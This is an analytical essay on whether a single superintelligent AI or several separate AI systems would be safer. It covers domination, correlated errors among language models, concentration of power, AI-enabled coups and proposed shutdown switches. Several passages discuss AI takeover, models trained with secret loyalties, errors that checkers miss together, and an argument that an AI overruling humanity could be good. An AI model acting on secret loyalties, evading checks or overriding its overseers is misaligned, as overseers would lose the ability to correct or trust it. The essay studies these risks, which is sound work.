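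Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Humans could not meet a superintelligence as equals, and they might try to please it as dogs try to please their owners.

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. A perfectly good God would be at least as powerful as a superintelligence, and people could not overthrow God either. Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons apply to God too. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore also hope that God does not exist, so those who would welcome God's existence have to reject one of its premises.

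Luck rejects the first. He thinks people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. To support this, he describes two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and fearful and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, the AI cannot act against human interests, so humanity goes ahead. In the other, the AI stops the attack. The second AI dominates humanity, yet Luck thinks its future is clearly better. He calls the ideal "optimal freedom", meaning as much freedom as people can have while something with good judgement can still stop them when it should. He compares this with parents, who dominate their children even when they bring them up well.

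Sparrow and Luck agree that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but disagree about how bad that would be. Their disagreement is smaller than their papers' titles suggest. Sparrow regards the prospect of becoming an AI's pets as a threat, but grants that in some circumstances people might have good reason to agree to it. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone.

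Luck's comparison with God has no force for people who would not want God to exist. His aliens example is stronger, but it concerns harm to others, which ordinary law also forbids, so it gives little support to an AI that overrules adults' decisions about their own lives. The comparison with parents is weaker still, because children grow up and leave their parents' control. Luck also accepts that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not.

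Yudkowsky did hope that humanity would grow up in this way. He described CEV as a breathing space, and expected people's direct votes to take over once their decisions matched what they would want on reflection. If that handover happened, it would answer part of Sparrow's objection. Until then, the AI would judge whether people were ready, and they could not make it hand over power sooner.

A fair comparison must also count the domination that exists now. A labourer in debt to a landlord is not free in Pettit's sense, and Sparrow himself mentions that many women and employees know what it is like to live at somebody else's whim. Separate efforts can dominate people too. Congolese families who sleep under donated nets have no vote on whether the donors pay for new ones. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so a Friendly AI might free a woman from her husband and a labourer from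 his landlord but still leave both under its power. They could sometimes escape a husband or a landlord, or get help from a court, but they would have nowhere to go to escape the AI. A working off switch would change this, but only if the public controlled it instead of the AI's owners.

### Solving one's own problems

In the questions and answers at the end of Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should accept an alien "gift" instead of improving itself until it could deal with its own problems. Yudkowsky replied that humans would have built the AI and intended it to fix things, so he would count this as humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". By that standard, a student who pays somebody to write an essay has also solved the problem, even without learning to write one. Whether this matters depends on whether humanity needs only to have its problems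 solved or needs to learn how to solve them.

Mathematicians faced a version of this question when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. Three days later, on 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They said AI companies were harming mathematics by treating its famous problems as a benchmark.

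The medallists explained that, in the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also give students problems to develop their skills. If a machine supplies answers faster than people can absorb them, the field gains true statements but may lose the people who understand them. The medallists thought AI could speed up genuine study, but said the outcome would depend largely on who controls it.

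More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but some prominent mathematicians did not. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, a Fields medallist himself, agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

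1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6.

He found that *n*th powers always end in a row of the same number, 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This did not prove the theorem, but when he met the subject again in class he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

Gowers declined to sign because he disagreed about the purpose of mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while he and others seek understanding largely to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large part of the profession that they had the wrong temperament.

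In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would not age well. Finding longitude once took great skill and attracted large rewards, he argued, and nobody now regrets that satellite navigation does it for them. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is the goal, but pointed out that universities and journals had for decades rewarded people for how many results they published.

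The dispute is a small test of whether informed people converge. The medallists and Gowers know the same facts and have thought about mathematics all their lives, yet they disagree about what it is for. Gowers described the same split 25 years earlier, so it predates the current argument about AI. An AI following CEV might treat this as a difference of taste and leave each mathematician alone, but a published proof solves the problem for everyone, including people who wanted to keep working on it.

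The medallists' worry also applies much more to some of the world's problems than to others. People with malaria want to be cured, even if researchers would then learn less from the disease. But a town that lets an AI settle all its quarrels may get fairer settlements and gradually lose the ability to reach its own. A Friendly AI could cure the malaria and leave the town to settle its own quarrels. The two kinds of problem would be harder to separate in mathematics, because a theorem that one person is enjoying trying to prove may be what an engineer needs to design a safer aircraft.

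## Whether one system or several is safer against error

An AI that served the right wishes could still make mistakes. In May 2004 Mark Waser described a hypothetical case on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. A Friendly AI thinks of an improvement to its own goals, tests it and adopts it. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the improvement becomes catastrophic for humanity. Waser's remedy was to have three more Friendly AIs in close contact with the first. They have not made the change, so they see the danger and outvote the mistaken AI, which is still mostly Friendly and reverses the change. Waser thought this was ordinary good engineering, and that a single point of failure was a very bad idea.

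In *Re: One or more AIs??*, Yudkowsky (2004) replied with part of a letter he had written a year earlier, in which he imagined a society that sends urgent messages by runner. If any part of a runner fails, such as the knees, heart or stomach, the message does not arrive, so the society learns never to rely on a single runner. Then a new kind of runner appears that can merge with another to form one runner with two of every part. This runner stops only if both copies of the same part fail.

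### Merged messengers

Suppose, for illustration, that a runner has three parts and each fails on 10% of journeys, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| One runner | 0.9³ | 72.9% |
| Two separate runners | 1 − (1 − 0.729)² | 92.7% |
| One merged runner with doubled parts | (1 − 0.1²)³ | 97.0% |

The merged runner does best because when one part fails, its duplicate can take over. If one runner's heart fails and the other's knees fail, two separate runners both stop, while the merged runner still has a good heart and good knees. Yudkowsky concluded that merging "cannot possibly be worse", since any failures that stopped the merged runner would also have stopped both separate ones. He thought people distrust a lone runner because human beings cannot merge, and that they wrongly extend this distrust to minds that could.

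He assumes that only the parts can fail. Suppose each runner also has a chance *d* of a design flaw that makes its spares useless, such as having learned the wrong road. Suppose too that different people designed the two separate runners, so a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in the other more likely. The merged runner, which has one design, succeeds with probability 0.970 × (1 − *d*). At least one of the two separate runners succeeds with probability 1 − [1 − 0.729 × (1 − *d*)]².

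If *d* is 5%, the merged runner is still ahead, 92.2% to 90.5%. The two arrangements are equal when *d* is about 8%. If *d* is 20%, the separate runners are ahead, 82.6% to 77.6%.

A common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several systems, destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The rocket carried two guidance computers in case one broke, but both ran the same program. When a number grew too large for the program to store, the backup shut down, and the main computer shut down a moment later for the same reason.

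A mistaken goal would be this kind of flaw in the single AI, because every spare copy would pursue the same goal. But separate AIs are safer only if their designs are independent. Suppose the two runners' designers went to the same school, so a flaw in one runner makes a flaw in the other more likely. With *d* at 20%, the merged runner becomes the better choice again once the chance that the second runner is flawed, given a flaw in the first, passes about 67%.

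Yudkowsky and Waser were closer on this than their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky saw no important difference between many minds and one mind with many parts, and Waser replied that one AI with enough internal partitions ought to count as several. Either way, the number of AIs matters much less than whether they would fail for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also doubted that having several AIs would protect people if none of them cared about people. He imagined two AIs of about equal strength, one that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. They might divide the solar system between them to avoid a fight, and both would gain by dividing up whatever humans were using too. Humans often extend fairness to outsiders because evolution gave them an instinct for it, whereas these AIs would act on calculation alone. Getting an AI to value people is therefore the same task whether there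 is one AI or a thousand. This is a good answer to the hope that rivalry will make AIs kind, but it doesn't really answer Waser, whose AIs already cared about people and needed somebody to catch an honest mistake.

### When one failure is enough

With the runners, one success is enough. With powerful AIs, one failure might be. Suppose there are ten AIs and each has an independent 5% chance of going badly wrong. If any one of them could destroy humanity, the total risk is

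1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

which is eight times the risk from a single AI. If a disaster needs at least six of the ten to go wrong, the risk is about three in a million. A common cause would change the second figure completely. If there were even a 1% chance of a flaw that all ten shared, the risk would be more than 1%, and the other nine AIs would have added almost no protection beyond that.

Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies for avoiding disaster by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as voters or governments, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one team with enough skill and money for a particular task. Which kind could work depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do, and people can't choose that.

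A majoritarian strategy could work if a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones, and if the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself. Researchers could then learn from one another's successes, and the law could require them to report their safety methods and penalise those whose AIs caused harm. Some mistakes would still happen, but humanity would survive them.

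Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed if one bad AI could destroy it in spite of all the Friendly ones and no AI could stop people from building more. Only a unanimous strategy would work in that case. He compared it to dealing cards until the ace of clubs turns up. If each new AI had a 5% chance of destroying humanity, the total risk would reach 92% by the fiftieth. He considered this balance of abilities unlikely.

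He thought the outcome would more likely depend mainly on the first AI to pass some threshold of ability, which he called a first-mover effect. One team could then decide the outcome by making that AI Friendly, but the team would have to succeed on its first try. He recommended preparing for this case because, if it did not arise, people could still switch to making most AIs Friendly.

Extra AIs make people safer in the majoritarian case, where it is enough for most AIs to be friendly, but put them in more danger in the unanimous case, where every AI must be. The best safety argument for a single system is that a Friendly AI could prevent dangerous rivals, so people would face the 5% chance of a bad AI only once. A supporter of several systems has to show either that one bad AI could be contained or that the single AI is much more likely to go wrong than its makers think.

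### Who has to approve

How a group copes with error also depends on its rules for making decisions. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two extreme ways of judging projects when every reviewer sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy, any one of several reviewers can approve it.

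Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The last row of the table shows a committee, which lies between the two extremes.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either of two may approve | 96% | 51% |
| At least two of three must approve | 89.6% | 21.6% |

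Requiring both approvals blocks more bad projects, and accepting either one lets more good projects through. If half of all proposals are good, requiring both is better when a bad project does more than about three-quarters as much harm as a good one does good. If it does less harm than that, accepting either one is better. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) went on to ask how much agreement a committee should require, given that reviews also take time and money. In the example, requiring two votes out of three approves more good projects and fewer bad ones than a lone reviewer does. But if all the reviewers made the same mistakes, every rule would approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

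How safe a group of AIs is against error depends partly on whether each can act alone. Waser's AIs need one another's consent, so a bad change has to fool most of them. In a multipolar world, rival AIs could each act alone, and a dangerous plan would go ahead if any one of them approved it.

Separate efforts can go wrong even when everybody means well. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called this the unilateralist's curse. If several altruistic agents can each take a step on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best. For example, if five laboratories each know how to make a virus spread faster, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish the method, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such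 cases.

A sensible society would let any group act alone in some cases and require many approvals in others. Any laboratory should be free to test a new malaria drug in a dish, since a failure there does little harm and a success helps everyone. It makes sense to require many approvals before releasing a genetic change designed to spread through wild mosquitoes, because nobody could reverse it. A single AI could apply the same two rules internally, but it would still need reviewers within it that did not tend to miss the same errors.

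### How a divided world limits failures

In a world of separate states, people can also limit the damage after a mistake. Rivals can overtake a badly run state, take in its emigrants and serve as a model for its reformers. Bostrom added that they may intervene, or even invade, and that their technology may gradually reach the people who stay. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket".

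Germany after 1945 shows how having more than one system can protect against error, and how a state can weaken that protection. More than two and a half million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop them. Those who stayed could still compare their lives with life in the West, which helped bring down the East German system in 1989. But this took forty years, and the failure stayed mostly inside one country. The same protection would be of little use against an engineered virus or an AI that could spread everywhere in a week.

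Dividing power makes it less likely that every place fails at once, but does not by itself make mistakes rarer. As with the twenty school districts, the average number of places with a bad policy is the same whether each chooses for itself or one equally fallible ministry chooses for all of them. If the chance of choosing a disastrous farm policy is 10%, a ministry in charge of ten provinces has a 10% chance of ruining them all at once, whereas the chance that ten provinces choosing independently all ruin themselves is one in ten billion. Some provinces would almost certainly do well, and they could send food to the others, which could copy their policies.

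Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, reached a similar result about managers. In their model, the quality of managers varies more over time in more centralised systems, because the ability of whoever appoints them affects the whole system. A centralised system with an extremely able AI at the top would be the best case within that variation.

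Bostrom answered his own worry by suggesting that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions within it, which would preserve examples to copy and places to move to. This variety would help if a good singleton had made a mistake about, say, farming or schools, but not if its own goals were mistaken, since it would use those goals to decide which societies to allow and whether anyone could leave. Bostrom also thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance and other security technology might be stable forever, so a bad one might never be replaced.

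### How often different AIs make the same mistakes

How much protection several AIs would offer depends on how independent their errors are. Nobody can measure this for superintelligences, but researchers have measured it for current commercial language models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice results, covering 71 and 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the second set the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

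The same researchers simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the models' shared errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result is a warning for separate efforts that all use AI. If 20 school districts take advice from similar models, their experiments may be much less independent than they look.

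Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of AIs is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

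An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes. Human panels were roughly twice as independent, which is a reason to keep people involved in checking AIs, although Kohli did not test whether mixed panels would do better.

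Separate systems can still help when their errors have a correlation of 0.39. If the two runners' design flaws were correlated to that degree, and each had a 20% chance of one, the separate runners would still do better than the 77.6% alternative, but at 79.3% instead of 82.6%. This is only an illustration, because errors about sentences may be a poor guide to errors in goals. AI companies use similar training methods, which could give their systems similar flaws, but they write different rules for how those systems should behave.

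Comparing models two at a time can hide the worst danger, which is that they all fail together. For example, two buildings might have three fire alarms each, with four equally likely outcomes every night. In the first building, either all three alarms fail or any one of them fails alone. In the second, either none fails or any two fail together. In both buildings, each alarm fails on half of all nights, and any given pair fails together on a quarter of them. But the first building has no working alarm on a quarter of nights, while the second always has at least one.

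Using several AI models gives less protection against error when they fail on the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though 17 problems are too few to make the exact ratio certain. Because no model solved those 17, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

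Voting often falls well short of even that ceiling. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test in which at least one of 15 models knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they tended to vote together. A vote could still be the safer choice for someone who doesn't have the answers and so may not know which model is best.

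### A different checker or a better one

It seems natural to have one company's AI check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps less than one might expect. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

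*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, they will both miss 0.5% of false claims. That share could be as high as 5% if the worse checker also missed every false claim the better one missed.

The researchers tested 15 models, using simple programs that read the models' internal activity to see which claims they treated as true. By one method, pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would lower the share that both miss from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving the better checker's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it further, to 1.9%. In the tests, the benefit of mixing families was small and unreliable. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by that method but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

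Researchers can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer, by checking whether a model's answers contradict each other. Suppose they ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, each must be wrong about one of them. But if both consistently get the comparison backwards, their answers will be as consistent as correct ones, and the check will miss the mistake. A group of AIs with the same mistaken goal could escape detection in the same way.

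### AIs that work together

Language models can also work as agents in teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, planning and software repair. Each arrangement had the same total computing budget.

| Arrangement | Average success |
|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% |
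| Several agents that never communicate | 37.0% |
| Several agents that debate with one another | 47.7% |
| Several agents under one coordinator | 46.3% |

The teams whose agents never communicated did worst. They failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%. But this was not a fair trial of Waser's idea, because a program joined the agents' answers together without comparing them or taking a vote, and each agent had only a share of the budget. The often-quoted claim from this work that such teams amplify errors 17.2 times is based on an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not on how often the teams failed.

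Results on individual tasks differed widely from the averages. A coordinated team did 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, where agents could study a company's filings, news and operations separately. Every kind of team did worse than one agent at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. This suggests that a single AI working on the world's problems would do better to divide up the work on some of them but not others.

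Waser wanted his AIs to communicate closely so that they could correct one another, but this contact can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked how many agents adopted an error planted in one agent's instructions. An agent is more likely to accept a claim if it hears it from several neighbours. If three neighbours each had an independent 30% chance of persuading an agent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Waser's three other AIs would be better able to outvote the first if each recorded its judgement before hearing from the rest.

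## Concentration of power, and ways to divide it

Several AIs that check one another can catch an honest mistake, but they don't protect against a goal their owners chose on purpose. Waser's four AIs could outvote a faulty member, but somebody would still own the computers they ran on. The owners would also gain power before the single AI was finished. Once a central project pulled well ahead, it could dominate everyone else even if its AI did exactly what its makers intended.

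### How one project gathers power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson studied this danger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. They asked whether the West, in practice the United States, should merge into one its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do practically all the work people are paid for. This choice is narrower than the one between the single AI and separate efforts, because a merged Western project would still have a Chinese rival and might not aim at a Friendly AI at all.

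Merging would remove the outsiders best able to expose abuse. People who build similar systems know what to look for, and competitors have a motive to publicise what they find. The merged project's own staff could still speak up, but anyone fired for it would have no rival project to join.

Outsiders matter most in detecting secret loyalties. An AI has a secret loyalty if its makers trained it to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everybody. Suppose a skilled team of testers has a 30% chance of finding one. Five such teams working independently would have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance that at least one found it. A single project would employ most of the people with the necessary skill, leaving few independent testers. The 83% is optimistic, though, because rival companies rarely let one another examine their models closely, and testers who look in the same places will miss the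 same things.

A merged project would also have less reason to share its AI. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems at prices people will pay, or lose customers. A sole project could keep its best systems for itself and offer everyone else an older version. That would widen the gap between the project and the malaria researchers in Ghana and Cape Town, whose work now benefits from tools anyone can use.

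The project would also grow closer to its government. Hadshar and Davidson point out that there is only one president, so a government can work more closely with one project than with five. This would bring the project state support but make the state a less independent judge of it.

A merged project could operate under rules against all this. The rules might require it to let many companies adapt and sell its models, publish what its AI could do, and stay out of the media and political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be weaker than competition, because the project could go back on them. A company that treats its customers badly starts losing them even if no regulator notices, but a merged project that broke its rules would lose nothing unless somebody could force it to comply. That could be difficult if the project already had the most powerful AI in the world.

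### Racing and theft

The usual argument for merging is that it would end a dangerous race. Suppose three companies are each about to release a system with a 10% chance of going badly wrong, and six more months of testing would cut this to 4%. A company that waits alone does little good, because its rivals will release their systems in the meantime. If the three merged into a single project, they could take the six months.

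Hadshar and Davidson accept the point but expect the benefit to be smaller than it implies. Teams inside one project may race each other, and a regulator could make all three companies wait. Companies also compete to look responsible by publishing safety research and finding faults in one another's systems.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Suppose American companies would reach AGI in 36 months and Chinese ones in 42, so the United States could pause for six months without falling behind. If pooling Western computers saved six months and China did not react, the lead would double to a year. If China pooled its own computers and saved nine months, the lead would shrink to three months, and both countries would have less time to prepare. A large official project might also be slow and bureaucratic. China might try to delay it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which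 makes most of the advanced chips. If politicians had justified the project as a way of beating China, they would find it harder to pause when a pause was most needed.

The other worry is theft of a model's "weights", the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the AI. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single project with the same defences would be safer unless its greater value attracted enough attacks to raise its risk above 27%. Hadshar and Davidson thought a merged project would be harder to steal from but more tempting, and could not tell which effect would be larger. They were more hopeful about keeping out criminals than about keeping out China, which has the skill and the strongest motive.

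### A tentative case against merging

Hadshar and Davidson concluded that merging projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but that nobody should be confident either way. They think it matters more whether an arrangement is well designed than whether it has one project or several.

Their verdict depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at under 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. The invented numbers below illustrate why that estimate matters. In both cases, merging cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth and raises the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 3% to 8%.

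| | AI takeover | Permanent dictatorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low danger from AI, several projects | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| Low danger from AI, one project | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| High danger from AI, several projects | 40% | 3% | 43% |
| High danger from AI, one project | 32% | 8% | 40% |

If both outcomes are equally bad, merging is worthwhile when the original risk of takeover is above 25%. Two people could therefore agree about every effect of merging and still disagree about whether to do it. Hadshar and Davidson also doubted that merging would reduce the risk of takeover by much, since it might speed up the race with China. If they are right, the case for several projects is stronger whatever the original risk.

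A survey of 272 experts offers some support for their view that governments can deal with racing more easily than with concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked the experts how likely various risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. On present policies, their average was 18.0% for the centralisation of power and 16.6% for competition between developers, too close to rank. With practical and affordable safeguards, the average fell to 7% for competition but only to 11% for centralisation. These are opinions, and each expert had to imagine the safeguards. The survey's definition of centralisation also covered the unequal sharing of AI's benefits, which is a much broader problem than dictatorship.

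Rising training costs may leave only a few organisations able to develop AGI, but not necessarily just one. This weakens the objection that there is no point discussing the number of projects because development will end up in one whatever anyone prefers. If training an AGI cost $100 billion and the market for it were worth $250 billion a year, two projects could each earn $125 billion and cover their costs in the first year. With three, each would earn about $83 billion. These figures assume that competition wouldn't lower prices, though it probably would.

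The leading project might also use its AI to improve its AI and pull so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Hadshar and Davidson took this risk very seriously but thought governments could prevent it, for instance by making the leader sell access to its models cheaply and submit to outside oversight. They also expected governments to become heavily involved for national security reasons, though a government can hire several companies, as it does for fighter aircraft.

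### Incorruptible machines and their builders

Yudkowsky argued that power tends to corrupt people because of how humans evolved. People who gained power and used it to benefit themselves and their relatives left more descendants, even if they had sincerely promised to do better. An AI did not evolve this way, so it would not become corrupt unless something in its design or training made it so.

This is a good reason not to assume that a powerful AI would act like a human dictator. But Yudkowsky was thinking of a mind that programmers would design deliberately. Companies now train models on vast amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who abused power, and a model could learn to abuse power from it.

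Evolution may not be the full explanation. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on neighbours, colleagues and customers who object when they behave badly. Somebody with absolute power can ignore objections, and soon stops hearing them. An AI in the same position could remain well-meaning and still go wrong because nobody could correct it.

The argument also does not cover the builders, who are human. They would choose the AI's goals, decide when it was ready and control it until then. Even honest builders might persuade themselves that they had to keep control longer because their rivals would do worse. Because the project could end up ruling the world, it would also attract people who wanted that power.

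Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to give people no reason to fight over who built the AI, since its goals would come from everybody. That works only if outsiders can confirm that the builders gave the AI those goals. They would have to rule out a version that looked the same but gave extra weight to the builders' wishes, which would be another form of secret loyalty.

### Seizing power with AI

Would-be dictators have always needed help from many people, who could refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the commanders refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

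They described three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obeyed only the head of state. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later bought, and those systems might pass the loyalties on when they helped to train their successors. A small group could also keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade far better than its opponents. All three would be easier to carry out if one project supplied everybody's AI.

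Better alignment doesn't help here, and may make things worse, because makers who intended a coup could rely on an aligned AI to help them. Davidson and his co-authors wanted developers to train AIs to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and outside experts to test AIs for secret loyalties. They also wanted legislatures and courts to have access to powerful AI, as well as the executive, and armies to buy their AI systems from more than one developer.

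Designing AIs to refuse orders is harder than it sounds. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be the lawful president, each with the support of some judges. If most of the army consists of AIs, the rule they use to recognise the president will determine who governs. Human soldiers would each choose whom to obey and might disagree, but thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same choice.

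### The American order of June 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of who can control the leading AI systems. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company cut off every customer to make sure it complied. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the company could not check the nationality of so many users.

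Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

Ten days before the shutdown, President Donald Trump had issued an executive order on AI that ruled out any mandatory licence for new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes this timing and reports that on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI got permission for a wide release in July. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as a sign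 that Anthropic had not been a special case.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely, but within two weeks the same government kept customers away from both companies' models. Counting companies can therefore make power look more divided than it is. The episode is weaker evidence that the government could use the models for its own ends, because keeping customers away from a model is easier than making a company change the model's goals or hand over its weights.

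Some people will see this as democracy working, because an elected government restrained companies whose products it considered dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, said the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected to the secrecy and the lack of rules. It gave the hypothetical example of officials secretly letting one political party use the newest models before an election and refusing the other.

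American courts are one possible check. In March, a federal judge ruled against the government in an earlier dispute, over its attempt to brand Anthropic a supply chain risk. But Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein as calling the June order "facially plausible" in law. His own objection, according to Small Wars Journal, is that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules on when to use it. When Conner (2026) discussed the government's framework for new models in *The Many Open Questions* in October, it had still not been published, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

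Foreigners had even less protection. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) interpreted the order as a warning to other countries not to build their future on American AI. A laboratory in Accra that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight and had no say in the decision. It could at least have switched to another company's model, which would be impossible if there were only one project.

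### A project run by several governments

If putting one government in charge of an AGI project would concentrate too much power, several governments could share it. Forethought explored this idea in two research notes in January 2026. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it will obey, and that the obvious choice is the project's own board. If that AGI quickly led to a superintelligence, the board could become, in effect, the world's government. Real control might then pass to the chief executive if the project belonged to a private company, or to the national leader if one country ran it. With several governments in charge, the others could resist if one turned authoritarian.

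Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban all other training of the most advanced models on their territory and hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary questions alone. Major questions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

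Under these rules, four founders together could stop the United States from changing the AI's goals. The other members would have at most 48% of the votes between them, so they could not change the goals without the United States. If most members found that the AI was treating outsiders badly, they would still need the United States' agreement to correct it.

Giving each member a vote does little to divide power if one of them can seize the machines. Half the data centres would be in the United States, so Forethought wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to switches that would shut the centres down. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. But a government with soldiers in the building might disconnect a switch before anyone abroad could use it. Encryption also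 offers limited protection, because ordinary methods of running an AI need its weights unlocked, and a thief or a rebellious host could copy them then.

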